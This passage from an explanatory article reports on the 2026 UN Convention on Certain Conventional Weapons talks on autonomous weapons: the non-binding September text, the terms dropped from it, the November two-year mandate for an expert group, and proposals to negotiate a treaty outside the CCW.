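The 128 parties agreed on the non-binding text in the early hours of September 5. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. The adopted version kept control ahead of human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after the United States, Russia and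 others insisted on changes. France supported the result but listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission settings among the missing elements.

The loss of "predictability" and "reliability" matters more for detectors than for geofences, because engineers can already prove that a geofence has both properties while its sensors work. Some of the idea survives, since the chair told the preparatory meeting that the text requires the weapon's use and anticipated effects to be understandable. According to an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the report does little more than restate existing law.

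### The November conference

The parties met again in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, formally proposed negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

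The compromise, reached early on November 21, gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu calling this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW. In October, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one country can't block a vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines moved their talks out of the CCW in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. South Africa, which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, argued in September against moving the talks, because the CCW includes states with very different security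 interests and military capabilities.
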